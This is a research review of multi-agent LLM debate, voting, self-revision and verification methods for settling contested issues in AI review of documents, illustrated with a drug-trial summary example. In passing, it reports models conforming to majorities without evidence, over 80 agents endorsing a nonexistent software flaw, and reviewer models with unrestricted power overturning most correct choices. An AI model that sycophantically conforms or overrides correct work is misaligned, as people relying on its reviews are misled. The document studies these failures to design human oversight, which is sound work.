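E[pₜ₊₁ | beliefs in round t] = pₜ

A single debate can help or harm, but the gains and losses cancel on average. The theorem assumes that each agent's belief equals the average belief of the agents it hears from, as when copies of one model all read one another's answers.

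Voting does help. A majority of the three reviewers is right 64.8% of the time before the discussion and, by the same calculation, 64.2% of the time after one round. Accuracy drops slightly because the reviewers have all read the same verdicts, which makes them more likely to be wrong together.

Reviewers of a contested issue start with unequal beliefs, since one of them raised it. Suppose each reviewer's urn holds ten balls, and Reviewer 3 has eight for "real" while the others have five each. After one round, Reviewer 3's expected belief falls from 80% to 75% and the others' rises from 50% to 52%. The average is still 60%, so the reviewers agree more but are, on average, no closer to the truth. Choi and colleagues prove a related result for agents with unequal beliefs.

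Their experiments used five copies of a model on seven sets of questions. With Qwen2.5-7B, a single agent averaged 72.1% accuracy and a plain vote 76.9%. When all the agents read one another's answers, accuracy was 73.8% after two rounds of debate and 70.5% after five. With Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy was 72.4% with the vote, 69.3% after two rounds of debate and 67.6% after five.

Qwen's gap between voting and debate comes entirely from two sets of mathematics questions. On arithmetic, the vote was right 99% of the time and the two-round debate 76%. A single agent was right 81% of the time, so debate seems to have been harmful rather than neutral. On the other five sets, the two-round debate was slightly more accurate than the vote, at 70.3% against 69.1%.

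Choi and colleagues also tried to make debate favour correct answers. When agents kept any correct answer once they had given it, Qwen's average after five rounds rose to 82.9%, but this requires knowing the answers in advance. Two practical versions treated the majority's answer as the correct one. They beat ordinary debate, but their best average, 76.3%, was just below that of the plain vote.

### When debate can beat a vote

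The martingale result depends on agents counting every answer equally. A good argument should count for more than a bad one, and Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection*, prove that debate beats a majority vote if it does. In their model, each answer reflects an underlying way of understanding the task, and agents use one another's answers to work out which understanding is correct. The main conditions are:

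- at least one agent starts from reasoning that fits the correct understanding better than any other;
- the correct understanding makes a right answer more likely;
- agents' answers are independent of one another once the understanding is fixed.

When reviewers disagree about whether an issue is real, one side must be right, but it may be right for a bad reason. The first condition requires sound reasoning, so if Reviewer 3 raised a false alarm, Reviewer 1 or 2 has to give a sound reason for rejecting it. The independence condition is harder to accept. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that it can fail if agents copy one another or share strong biases, and models often make correlated errors.

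Their own results are mixed. On LLMBar, where models judge which response better follows an instruction, debate beat the vote for all four models tested, by 1.0 to 4.1 percentage points. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, debate raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 53.9% to 55.3% but lowered Qwen2.5-7B's from 62.4% to 58.5%.

Another way to give good answers more weight is to count confident answers more heavily. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extends the urn model so that agents add more balls for confident answers. The paper proves that if confident answers are more often right, the expected belief in the right answer rises from round to round. In the example with five balls per urn, if each right verdict adds two balls and each wrong one adds one, the expected chance of being right rises from 60% to 66%. If wrong verdicts are the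 confident ones, so that they add two balls and right ones add one, it falls to 53%.

Models don't reliably meet this condition without training. Zhu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to teach two small models to state accurate confidence and to use the confidence of others. The trained Qwen2.5-7B beat a plain vote of the original model on all eight sets of questions, by 0.2 to 3.9 points. Since the training also rewarded correct answers, confidence may not account for the whole gain.

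Yoa, Sim and colleagues (2026) point out in *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* that these theories are compatible because they describe different conditions. Their system has one model answer alone and consults another only if the first model's word probabilities suggest doubt. SummQ similarly debates only contested issues. However, the paper's proof that its system improves accuracy assumes that a model becomes more accurate when it reads a correct answer, which is the main point in dispute.

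### Seven judges and 600 programs

In *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, Shu (2026) examined how judges respond to one another's verdicts. Seven models from seven providers, including Claude Haiku, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, judged whether 600 short programs were correct. The answer key came from running each program on a full set of tests. The judges first gave independent verdicts. Then, in each of three debate rounds, they saw the other six verdicts, with up to 400 characters of reasoning for each, and decided again.

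The main results cover the 291 programs for which every judge gave a readable verdict in every round:

| | Before debate | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous verdicts | 39.5% | 95.2% | 98.6% | 99.3% |
| Majority verdict correct | 91.8% | 92.4% | 92.4% | 92.4% |
| Individual verdicts changed | – | 11.8% | 0.7% | 0.1% |

Debate corrected the majority verdict on two programs and never made a correct one wrong, a difference that chance could easily produce. Reviewers moved towards agreement almost entirely in the first round, so limiting a debate to one round, as SummQ does by default, wouldn't prevent that.

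Shu checked which way judges moved in a larger set of 323 programs with readable verdicts before the debate and after round one. Apart from six cases in which the other judges were tied, 260 of 270 changes (96.3%) were towards the majority that the judge had seen. In one case, a judge that had correctly found a bug withdrew its objection because most reviewers considered the program correct, and it cited nothing in the code.

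The debate did the most harm by removing disagreement that could have flagged wrong verdicts. Before the debate, the majority was wrong on 24 of the 291 programs, and 16 of those verdicts were split. By round three it was wrong on 22, all unanimously. A system that sends split verdicts to a person would have caught two thirds of the errors before the debate and none afterwards. Larger groups can also agree on something false. More than 80 agents in all endorsed the nonexistent software flaw that Agarwal describes, including some that were instructed to refute it.

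Shu also tried replacing one judge's vote with the result of running a fifth of the tests. Before the debate, 8 of the 2,037 possible replacements changed the majority verdict, all for the better, though they involved only two programs. After each debate round, no replacement changed the verdict, because hardly any votes were still close.

In the worked case, requiring both other reviewers to endorse a contested issue protected precision better than requiring only one. But if reviewers see one another's verdicts before the final vote, most two-to-one majorities are likely to become unanimous, and the strict rule would accept nearly the same issues as the lenient one. To keep the benefit of the strict rule, a system should count the verdicts reviewers give before they read anyone else's.

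### What caused the agreement

Shu repeated the first round with parts of the debate removed. The comparison covers 280 programs with readable verdicts under every condition:

| What the judges saw before deciding again | Unanimous verdicts |
|---|---|
| Independent first verdicts, for comparison | 43.2% |
| Only a request to take a second careful look | 83.6% |
| Random verdicts with stock reasons | 78.2% |
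| The other judges' real verdicts, without reasons | 89.6% |
| The real verdicts with reasons | 93.9% |

Most of the increase occurred when judges reconsidered their verdicts without any information about the others. Models can therefore converge separately, and their agreement doesn't show that they persuaded each other. Showing judges the others' real verdicts added six percentage points, and including the reasons added another 4.3. Even the gain from including reasons may not reflect persuasion, since the reasons also made the prompt longer and changed its layout.

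The judges changed about as many verdicts under each condition (10.4% to 11.8%), but the verdicts they were shown affected the direction of the changes. When Shu showed them random verdicts, 89.5% of the changes were towards the random majority. On the programs that allowed a comparison, GLM-5-Turbo changed 0.7% of its verdicts in a real debate, while Doubao-Seed-1.6 changed 26.1%. Ranking the judges by how often they changed their verdicts gave almost the same order with random verdicts, so a test with made-up opinions could help to screen candidates for a panel.

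Shu's results leave out many of the hard cases, because the experiment dropped a program as soon as any judge gave an unreadable answer. Of the 277 programs lost in the first round, 31.1% had started with a four-to-three vote, compared with 3.7% of those that remained. The majority had been right on only 70.8% of the lost programs, against 92.0% of the rest. Doubao-Seed-1.6 was involved in 256 of the losses, but with it removed from the panel, unanimity among the other six judges still rose from 55.4% to 95.3% in one round.

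The finding about conformity therefore looks solid, and a smaller test on mathematics problems gave a similar result. The finding about accuracy is less informative for contested issues because only 10 of the 291 programs began with a four-to-three vote, too few to tell whether debate settles close cases correctly.

### Debate about claims and evidence

In *More Debate, Same Evidence*, Ji (2026) tested a task that resembles checking a summary against its source more than checking a program does. A panel decided whether the supplied evidence supported a claim. The panel was three copies of GPT-5.5 Chat: a skeptic that looked for contradictions, an advocate that accepted paraphrase and direct inference, and an expert that checked whether the evidence covered the whole claim. They judged separately, read one another's arguments and judged again. Fixed rules, mainly a majority vote, then determined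 the verdict.

Ji compared the panel with a single GPT-5 mini on 1,950 examples from six datasets. The last two columns show how the panel's results differed from the single model's, in percentage points:

| Dataset | Single model's accuracy | Panel's accuracy | Supported claims accepted | Unsupported claims caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VitaminC (edited Wikipedia facts) | 76.8% | 85.3% | +18.0 | −1.1 |
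| Composed (four claims joined together) | 48.5% | 50.5% | +3.6 | +0.3 |
| RAGTruth (answers from retrieved text) | 63.8% | 65.8% | −6.7 | +10.7 |
| HaluEval (question answering) | 82.4% | 82.9% | +2.4 | −1.3 |
| WiCE (Wikipedia claims) | 82.8% | 80.9% | −8.0 | +4.1 |
| SciFact (scientific claims) | 81.3% | 76.9% | −7.1 | −1.7 |

The change in accuracy ranged from a gain of 8.5 points to a loss of 4.4. Only the gains on VitaminC and Composed and the loss on SciFact were statistically significant. On Composed, the panel still did no better than chance.

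On RAGTruth and WiCE, the panel caught more unsupported claims but accepted fewer supported ones, as a stricter reviewer would. On VitaminC it became more lenient, which helped because the single model had rejected too many supported claims. Such shifts can raise accuracy on one kind of text and lower it on another without making the reviewers better at telling real errors from false alarms.

None of these differences isolates the effect of debate, because the panel and the single model used different versions of GPT-5. When Ji substituted a reasoning model as the single judge, the panel's 8.5-point gain on VitaminC became a 1.3-point loss. Ji did not compare the panel with a single GPT-5.5 Chat judge, or with a vote of three judges that had not read one another's arguments.

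The results from within the panel are more useful. Ji measured how far each second-round argument differed in meaning from everything in the first round, on a scale where zero means no difference. The median was 0.068, so most arguments largely repeated the first round. The agents' confidence was also a poor guide to whether they were right. When they were at least 90% confident, they were right about 58% of the time, slightly less often than when they were 60% to 70% confident. Across all answers, confidence still had a weak positive correlation with being right (0.10), so by Zhu and colleagues' reasoning, giving confident answers more weight might help these agents a little.

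One comparison, on WiCE, does favour discussion. The panel was right 83.6% of the time when agents could read the full earlier exchange and 78.8% when they could not. Accuracy on SciFact ranged from 73.2% to 81.2% depending on the order of speaking. The first speaker tended to pull the panel towards its own role's preference, so a system should have reviewers write their first verdicts at the same time, or vary the order.

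### Right majorities lost and wrong ones repaired

Debate can change more verdicts than the change in accuracy suggests. In one example from *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate* (Li, Liu and Yuen, 2026), three copies of GLM-4.6 debated 200 multiple-choice questions. Accuracy fell only from 76.0% to 75.5%, but the debate turned six right majorities into wrong ones and corrected five wrong ones.

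Their main study covers 6,925 debates on MMLU-Pro, a difficult test of general knowledge and reasoning. Three copies of a model answered separately and then debated for three rounds. The debates overturned 253 correct majorities, 149 of which first went wrong in round one. Across the 14 models Li and colleagues compared on this test, the share of correct majorities overturned ranged from zero for a DeepSeek model to nearly half for one Qwen model.

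Li and colleagues tested a rule of keeping the first vote whenever it differs from the later one. In the 6,525 debates among open-weight models, this would have saved 251 right majorities that debate overturned but lost 804 wrong ones that debate corrected, lowering accuracy by 8.5 points. The rule would be worthwhile only if spoiling a right answer were at least 3.2 times as bad as failing to correct a wrong one.

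This is the strongest evidence here that debate can improve on an initial vote, and it conflicts with what Choi and colleagues found. Ties may explain part of the difference. Three agents choosing among many options can each give a different answer, a tie that can't occur when three reviewers vote yes or no. Li and colleagues broke such ties by taking the option that came first alphabetically, which decided about 10% of the votes they checked. A debate that only brought the agents to agree on the most plausible option would then count as correcting the initial vote.

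A follow-up study by Li and colleagues supports this explanation. They gave agents the same instructions to revise but showed them only their own earlier answers. Across 12 settings, revising alone was 1.4 to 4.8 points less accurate than debate when ties counted as wrong. When each tie instead earned the credit expected from a random choice among the tied answers, the difference ranged from 1.6 points in favour of debate to 0.4 points against it. Much of the benefit of seeing other agents' answers therefore came from helping the agents settle on one answer.

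More reasoning effort reduced both kinds of change. With it, the model gpt-oss-20b overturned 33 of 1,491 right majorities instead of 43 of 1,384. It also corrected 49 of 402 wrong majorities instead of 78 of 488, partly because better first verdicts left fewer to correct.

### Revising alone

Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, compared debate with isolated self-correction, in which each agent reviews its own answer without seeing anyone else's. Their teams had ten copies of a small model and two rounds of revision. In a further control, agents read other agents' reasoning about unrelated problems. The table shows how often the team's final vote was right, next to the accuracy of a single answer:

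| Test and model | Single answer | Debate | Unrelated reasoning | Revising alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, Qwen2.5-7B | 25.6% | 58.8% | 63.2% | 61.0% |
| Arithmetic, Ministral-3-8B | 24.7% | 20.7% | 31.3% | 48.3% |
| Arithmetic, Llama-3.1-8B | 19.7% | 39.3% | 40.3% | 41.0% |
| Science and logic, Qwen2.5-7B | 57.3% | 60.7% | 65.0% | 66.7% |
| Science and logic, Ministral-3-8B | 53.7% | 62.0% | 65.3% | 65.3% |
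| Science and logic, Llama-3.1-8B | 46.0% | 45.0% | 43.7% | 47.7% |

Revising alone beat debate in all six comparisons, though for Llama the difference could be due to chance. Debate also used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens. On arithmetic, Qwen scored more than twice as high after debate as with a single answer, but revising alone did slightly better, so comparing debate only with a single answer would have overstated its benefit.

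One result looks contradictory. On science and logic, Qwen agents abandoned 12.9% of their right answers in a debate round and corrected 18.9% of their wrong ones, yet the team did worse than with isolated revision. Bertalanič and Fortuna blame the vote, but there is a simpler explanation. If a share a of the answers is right, v is the rate of abandoning right answers and r the rate of correcting wrong ones, then the share that is right after a round is

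a(1 − v) + (1 − a)r

This equals a when a = r / (r + v), which is about 59% for these rates. Above that level, debate loses more right answers than it gains, because there are more to lose. Qwen's single answers were already 57.3% right, so debate could improve accuracy only a little.

The same formula applies to reviewers. If they already judge 80% of contested issues correctly, debate improves their accuracy only if the share of wrong verdicts it corrects is more than four times the share of right verdicts it overturns.

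These models were small, and each agent saw only a shortened version of the others' reasoning, with the most confident answers first. But *Temporal Consistency for LLM Reasoning Process Error Identification* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in error detection itself. Five copies of a model had to find the first wrong step in a mathematical solution, or report that there was none. The table shows results on ProcessBench, a set of 3,400 solutions. Here F1 combines accuracy on faulty solutions with accuracy on sound ones.

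| Model | Single pass | Vote | Debate | Repeated self-checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 52.9 | 54.2 | 54.6 | 58.2 |
| GPT-4o | 62.5 | 65.9 | 66.8 | 69.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B | 54.8 | 64.8 | 61.7 | 71.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B | 29.3 | 48.9 | 57.6 | 67.2 |

Compared with a plain vote, debate made little difference for the GPT models, helped one DeepSeek model and hurt the other. Guo and colleagues suggest that debate can favour the wrong side because flawed reasoning often comes with a long justification, while a correct verdict may need only a short one. Self-checking avoids this because no agent reads another's argument.

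The comparison is uneven because self-checking could run for ten rounds and debate had only one exchange, so some of self-checking's advantage may come from the extra computation. Revising alone also has a drawback, because Shu found that judges who only took a second look lost most of their disagreement. A system that uses self-checking should therefore record the first verdicts.

### From whole verdicts to single issues

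Nearly all these experiments score one answer to a whole question. No published study seems to have tested debate on each issue raised by only one of several reviewers and checked the verdicts against known errors.

*Adversarial Review* (2026) comes closest, though it uses code instead of prose. In its system, a reviewer lists problems with a code change and a critic responds. The first version had an F1 of 0.457, the lowest of four methods (the other three scored about 0.50). In one case, the reviewer reported a real bug along with two or three doubtful concerns. The critic endorsed them all and added another speculative bug, and the judge considered three of the five resulting comments fabricated. In another case, the reviewer approved the code and answered the critic with a general argument that cited no code, so a real bug disappeared from the review. After changes to the prompts, F1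 rose to 0.533, the highest of the four. These scores cover whole reviews, so they don't show how often the exchange judged an individual finding correctly.

The evidence on conformity should apply to any debate in which reviewers see one another's verdicts. The reviewer who raised a contested issue starts out alone and is likely to give way if the others reject it, whether or not the issue is real. Telling the panel that only one of three reviewers raised the issue could have a similar effect before anyone has checked it. It would be safer to present the issue without saying who raised it or how many reviewers did. Shu's findings about displayed majorities apply less to SummQ, whose printed debate prompt doesn't include the other reviewers' verdicts.

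The evidence on accuracy applies less well to document review. Choi, Bertalanič, Li and their colleagues mostly had models answer from memory or by reasoning, so agents could offer each other little beyond opinions. Reviewers of a long document can quote it. If one reviewer quotes a sentence limiting the results to patients under 65, the others can check evidence they may have overlooked. Such a quotation could give correct arguments more weight, as accurate confidence does in Zhu and colleagues' model. Ji's agents added little that was new, but they were all judging a single claim against the same supplied evidence. Debate may therefore help more when the decisive passage is hard to find, although these experiments don't test that.

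Contested issues are also harder than average. In Shu's experiment, the majority's first verdict was right on 65.3% of the programs with a four-to-three vote and 85.5% of the rest. By the formula for gains and losses, debate can help more when fewer first verdicts are right. But reviewers' arguments are also most likely to be wrong on hard cases.

To test debate directly, researchers could plant errors in texts, have three reviewers list issues independently, and keep the issues that only one reviewer raised. They would then put those same issues through an independent vote, a second look without peers, and a full debate. They would score real errors and false alarms separately, because a debate that upholds more of both is only more lenient. If the methods were tested on separate sets, each would need about 360 real contested issues to give the usual 80% chance of detecting a difference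 between upholding 70% of them and upholding 60%. At the rates in the worked case, that is about 60 texts with 20 errors each. Testing every method on the same issues would probably require fewer.

False alarms are harder to score, as the disagreements among the judges in *Auditing AI peer reviewers* showed. If a complaint matches no planted error, people would need to check it against the source before the debate begins, so that the reviewers' arguments don't influence the answer key.

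## Other ways to settle a contested issue

A debate lets reviewers read one another's opinions, but it may not produce new evidence. Other ways to settle an issue include checking the facts behind the complaint, requiring proof before making a change, bringing in a new reader, or asking a person.

Reviewer 3's complaint about the drug trial summary combines three claims: the report limits the results to patients under 65, the summary doesn't state that limit, and the summary should state it. Anyone can check the first two by reading both texts, but the third is a matter of judgement, which some of these methods can't settle.

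### Checking the facts behind a complaint

Complaints often rest on facts that they don't state. A reviewer who asks why a paper lacks a comparison with a standard method assumes that the comparison is missing, and the complaint fails if the paper reports it. Song, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *PremiseCheck*, describe a system that spells out such assumptions and tests them:

1. GPT-5.5 rewrites a comment about a paper as one to six premises, each of them either true or false. It doesn't see the paper.
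2. Jev, a cheap model that returns probabilities instead of text, estimates whether the paper alone can settle each premise or whether the answer depends on general knowledge.
3. Jev reads the paper and estimates the probability that each premise is true.
4. The comment gets the score of its weakest premise, min(p₁, …, pₖ), because one false premise is enough to make it factually wrong.

The test used 9,267 comments on 217 papers, with labels based on experts' judgements. The table gives the AUROC, the chance that a random wrong comment gets a lower score than a random correct one. Random guessing would give an AUROC of 50%.

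| Method | Language processing | Machine learning | Natural science | Cost per comment, language processing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 reads paper and comment | 63.2% | 66.9% | 67.8% | $0.0217 |
| Jev reads paper and comment | 49.9% | 61.2% | 58.7% | $0.0005 |
| PremiseCheck | 63.0% | 68.7% | 67.5% | $0.0111 |
| PremiseCheck, GPT-5.5 without reasoning | 63.1% | 63.7% | 66.0% | $0.0053 |

PremiseCheck is about as accurate as GPT-5.5 at half the cost, but neither is very accurate. The worked case assumes a debate that upholds 70% of real contested issues and 20% of false ones, which would score 75% on the same scale.

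Only 4.8% of the comments on language-processing papers contained a factual error. Errors were two to three times as common among the 5% of comments with the lowest PremiseCheck scores, so at least 85% of those comments were correct. A list of contested issues probably contains a much higher share of false alarms, so a low score there would be a better reason for doubt.

Checking a whole review at once worked better than checking each comment separately. On the language-processing papers, GPT-5.5 without reasoning scored 67.8% this way, at 8% of the cost of the separate GPT-5.5 checks in the table's first row. A version of PremiseCheck scored 69.0% at 20% of that cost. Averaging the two rankings gave 71.5%. A review panel has its full list of contested issues before it settles any of them, so it could also check them all at once.

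To check a reported omission, it is better to ask whether the summary contradicts the complaint's premises than whether it supports them. For example, one premise of Reviewer 3's complaint is that the age limit is missing from the summary. Writers rarely mention what they leave out, so if Jev has to decide whether the summary supports this premise, a real omission may look like a false alarm. Asking about contradiction instead of support raised PremiseCheck's AUROC from 63.3% to 67.5% on the natural-science papers.

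For those papers, GPT-5.5 also labels opinions, which Jev normally skips. "The summary should state the limit" would count as an opinion, so PremiseCheck could help confirm that the caveat is missing but not that its absence is an error.

The rewriting step can also distort a complaint. This step caused 58% of the false alarms that Song and colleagues examined in the language-processing reviews, usually because a premise added to or blurred what the reviewer had said. For example, if Reviewer 3's complaint that "the age limit is missing" became "the summary does not mention age", a line about the patients' average age would refute a claim that Reviewer 3 never made.

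### Requiring proof before a change

In *Who May Overrule the Agent?*, Ali (2026) studied how much power a reviewer should have to enforce its recommendations. One model was given seven options and had to choose the one that was best for the whole group among those that met a fixed constraint. A second model then reviewed the choice.

Under the first rule, the reviewer's recommendation always took effect. Under the second, it took effect only if the reviewer reported figures showing that the original choice broke the constraint and the replacement satisfied it. A program checked these figures against the task's data.

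With unrestricted power, Qwen3-8B and Mistral-Small-24B each spoiled 85 of 96 correct choices. The proof requirement prevented all of this damage, because no valid proof can exist against a choice that satisfies the constraint. It also blocked improvements to choices that were allowed but not the best. In a second set of tasks, about funding public projects, this reduced the share of such choices that ended up correct by 51 percentage points for Qwen and 88 for Mistral.

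Letting reviewers keep the original choice or pass the case on was not a reliable substitute. In a test with 48 correct choices, Qwen kept all of them and Mistral replaced all of them. Qwen also kept 19 of 48 choices that broke the constraint, and neither model ever passed a case on. Both models are small, so stronger reviewers may behave differently, but the results are a good reason to test a reviewer before letting it change a text.

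A similar rule for text review could require quotations. If the complaint is a wrong date, a program can confirm that the quotations from the summary and the report are genuine, though someone still has to judge whether they conflict. No quotation can prove that the summary omits the age limit, so that complaint could stand until someone quotes a passage from the summary that states the limit, much as in the per-fact pipeline for clinical notes.

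Deciding whether the summary needs the limit resembles choosing between allowed options, and the reviewer has no power over such choices under Ali's proof rule. The rule could cover this decision only if the instructions included a checkable requirement, such as "state any age limit on the results".

### A second model as a filter

In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) looked for objective mistakes in published AI papers, such as wrong formulas and contradictions between text and tables. One GPT-5 call lists possible mistakes, then a separate verifier call checks each one and removes false alarms. The process costs less than $0.50 per paper.

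To measure precision, the researchers checked 316 reported mistakes in 60 papers and confirmed 263 (83.2%). To measure recall, they planted 90 mistakes in copies of five of their own papers, and the system found 60.0% on average. Recall was highest for mathematics (66.7%) and lowest for cross-references (53.8%).

These are good results for a method that uses so little compute, but they don't show how much the second call contributed, because the paper doesn't report how many complaints the filter removed or how many of those were correct. Each of the 60 papers also had at least one mistake that the system classified as substantive, so precision could be lower on ordinary papers.

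A second reader can repeat the first one's mistakes if both work from the same faulty text, so the second reader should see the original page. In one false alarm, the software that converted a paper to text dropped a square root sign, which made a correct formula look wrong.

The proposed correction for a confirmed mistake can also be wrong. The system proposed corrections for 207 confirmed mistakes, and only 157 of the corrections were right. When a panel accepts a contested issue, it should check the proposed correction separately.

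A verifier with a veto can do harm. *EviSearch* (Ahuja, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that fills in a table of 133 facts about each clinical trial from the published report. In one version, a verifier read the cited page and the system rejected any value that the verifier could not reproduce. Of the rejected values, 53% were correct. The verifier had sometimes failed to find a value, which doesn't show that the value was absent.

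The same mistake could affect the ruling on a contested omission. A verifier that misses the age limit in the report would wrongly reject Reviewer 3's complaint, and one that misses the limit in a summary that does state it would wrongly uphold the complaint. In the final version of EviSearch, a failed check no longer removes a value automatically. The model that makes the final decision receives the verifier's reading, and values the verifier could not reproduce go to a person.

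### Experts and fact-checkers

People can know things that none of the reviewers know, and they can judge importance. Cecil and Freedman (2026) tested this in *Beyond Majority Vote* with chatbot answers to medical questions. Medical professionals, students in medical training and AI researchers first marked errors in each section of an answer. GPT-5 then checked the sections separately.

The study sent 834 disputed or suspect sections to medical experts and to fact-checkers, who had to find sources. In 402 sections, the first annotators disagreed with one another. In another 389, only the model had reported an error. Another 35 contained a deliberately inserted error that everyone had missed, and in the last eight, only the annotators had found an error.

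| | Medical experts | Fact-checkers |
|---|---|---|
| Sections with an error, out of 834 | 692 | 596 |
| Recall of a first annotator | 21% | 20% |
| Recall of the model | 71% | 80% |
| Share of the model's reports upheld | 90% | 87% |
| Agreement between two adjudicators | 81% | 67% |
| Pay per hour | $130 | $30 |

The first annotators therefore missed about four in five of the errors in the final reference lists. The medical professionals among them found 11% to 12% of the errors, while the AI researchers found 35% to 37%. Part of the gap may be because only the researchers had to look things up, but the two groups also read different sections.

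The experts' 90% and the fact-checkers' 87% cover all 592 sections in which the model reported an error. The study gives no separate rate for the 389 that only the model had reported. Even if all the rejected reports were among those 389, the experts would have upheld about 84% of them and the fact-checkers about 80%. When Cecil and Freedman applied the method to an existing medical dataset, experts upheld 51 of 65 reports that the original annotators had not made.

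These rates are far higher than in the worked case, where 19% of contested issues are real. A report from a single reviewer can be very reliable if the others miss most errors, as the annotators did here. Without adjudication, the model would have looked useless, because its precision was 2% when measured only against sections on which all the annotators agreed.

The model's measured recall is probably too high, because its own reports helped determine which sections the adjudicators saw. In new runs whose reports had not gone to adjudication, GPT-5 found about 67% of the errors on the experts' list and 74% of those on the fact-checkers' list.

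The experts' verdicts were not fully independent of the complaints either. The experts found an error in 65% of their judgements before reading the complaints and in another 20% after reading them, but the question at that stage told them to assume that the complaints were correct. Some changes were sensible. One expert initially accepted a passage saying that both Crohn's disease and ulcerative colitis cause greasy stools, then agreed with the model that ulcerative colitis usually doesn't. But the question's wording could also have led experts to accept false alarms.

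One disputed section shows why adjudicators need a rule for omissions. A parent asked whether a child with worsening lungs needed higher doses, and the chatbot advised calling the doctor. A first annotator complained that the answer didn't mention antibiotics or ventilation. Both adjudicators ruled that the answer contained no factual error, although the expert thought the extra information would help. If an adjudicator is asked only "Is the summary inaccurate?", they could dismiss Reviewer 3's complaint about the missing age limit for the same reason. The adjudicator needs to be asked whether the summary should have included the limit.

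### Using disagreement to choose what people check

People can't check everything, so a system has to select which items they review. In EviSearch, one model reads the whole trial report, including its figures, while another searches the text for relevant pages. A third model, the verifier, extracts the facts independently before it receives their answers, then chooses the final values. A person then checks the entries on which the first two models disagree and any values the verifier could not reproduce.

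These were 15.6% of all entries but contained 40% of the errors. If a person corrected every wrong entry among them, accuracy would rise from 91.7% to 95.2%. Checking the same number of entries at random would raise it only to 93.0%.

The models' disagreements were more useful for deciding what a person should check than for improving the models' own decisions. The third model's choices were 91.7% accurate, slightly below the 92.3% that the searching model achieved alone. The gain from human checking is an upper limit, because Ahuja and colleagues simulated a person who never makes mistakes.

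Even so, 60% of the errors were outside the group that people would check. Many were probably entries that both models had left empty, since checking those too would raise accuracy to 98.0%. But people would then have to check 63% of the table. A panel that refers only contested issues to people can similarly miss errors that its reviewers agree on, such as the false claims unanimously accepted in *JuryProbe*.

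### Trials and larger panels

In PaperJury's trials, models still make the decision, but they see different evidence. The defender can draw on the whole manuscript, while the jury judges the complaint from the relevant passages. This is meant to prevent the jury from simply adopting the original reviewer's view. If the jurors don't agree enough, the issue can go to a larger panel.

The verdict can be that the complaint is wrong, that the system can fix the problem, or that the author has to decide. Leaving the decision to the author would suit the missing caveat if everyone agreed that the summary lacked it but disagreed about whether it was needed.

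Human experts who didn't know the system's verdicts agreed with 134 of the 151 they could judge. In a test on six papers, replacing the trial with a single judgement reduced agreement from 88% to 73%. Removing the fixed routing rule reduced it to 81% and increased running time from 2.4 to 3.5 hours per paper. The trial therefore seems to improve verdicts, but Wang and colleagues did not test its parts separately, so the improvement could come from the defence, the jury's evidence or just having more votes. They also did not measure the effect of the larger panel.

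### Overturning a majority

A larger panel can still outvote the one reviewer who is right. *Minority Sentinel* (He, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) studies when to side with that reviewer. GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 debated 1,754 questions, mostly about science, mathematics and common sense. The final vote was two to one on 686 questions, and the lone model was right on 175 of those.

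The researchers trained a classifier, a small statistical model, to predict these cases from 22 features of the debate, including how often models changed their answers, how much support each side received and how highly GPT-4o rated each side's reasoning. The table compares the classifier's reversals with those of two simpler methods. The last column shows right reversals minus wrong ones, as a share of all 1,754 questions.

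| Method | Right reversals | Wrong reversals | Share right | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always side with the lone model | 175 | 511 | 25.5% | −19.2% |
| GPT-4o reads the debate and decides | 70 | 94 | 42.7% | −1.4% |
| Trained classifier | 39 | 9 | 81.2% | +1.7% |

GPT-4o restored more correct answers than the classifier did, but it overturned even more. The classifier did better by rarely overruling the majority, though it left 136 of the 175 correct lone answers outvoted. Most of its success didn't depend on GPT-4o's ratings, because without them it still made 32 correct reversals and seven wrong ones.

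The result is somewhat optimistic because He and colleagues chose the classifier's threshold for each set of questions using the same predictions they then scored. The best single threshold for all the questions gave a net gain of 1.1%. They trained the classifier on questions with known answers, so a review team would need a few hundred past disputes with reliable verdicts to use it on contested issues. The classifier would then estimate whether Reviewer 3 is likely to be right from how the debate went, without checking either text for the age limit.

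### Which method for the missing caveat

The methods differ most in whether they can judge importance:

| Method | Is the age limit in the report but not in the summary? | Should the summary include it? | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| PremiseCheck | gives a probability | no answer | about 1 cent per comment |
| Proof requirement | can prove presence, not absence | only with a written rule | not reported |
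| Second model as a filter | yes, but may overlook a passage | gives an opinion | under $0.50 per paper, including the search for errors |
| Fact-checker | yes | only with clear criteria | $30 per hour |
| Medical expert | yes | yes, though experts may disagree | $130 per hour |
| PaperJury | yes | can refer it to the author | 2.5 hours and 6.8 million tokens per paper for the whole system |
| Trained classifier | predicts who is right | predicts who is right | a debate, plus past disputes for training |

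A text can have too many contested issues to send them all to people. The worked case has about 30 per text, 24 of them false alarms. At five minutes each, checking all 30 would take two and a half hours and cost about $75 with a fact-checker or about $325 with a medical expert. PremiseCheck would cost around 33 cents for all 30 at the rate for language-processing papers, and separate debates would cost about $15 at the rate estimated for SummQ's film scripts.

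It therefore makes sense to start with quick checks of what the texts contain. An exact quotation of the age limit from the summary would end the dispute over the caveat without an expert. If nobody can find one, the remaining question is whether the limit matters, and a person or a written rule can settle that better than another search.

### Recording the first votes

A system can direct people to disputed issues only if it knows where the reviewers disagreed. Debate removed nearly all of that disagreement in Shu's experiment, so the system has to record the first votes before reviewers see any arguments.

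Reviewers 1 and 2 may have overlooked the caveat, so the original lists of issues are not enough for this. The system should show each of them the issue separately, without saying who raised it, and ask for a verdict and a quotation. If Reviewer 1 then accepts the issue and Reviewer 2 rejects it, that two-to-one split is a reason to ask a person, even if all three agree after a debate.

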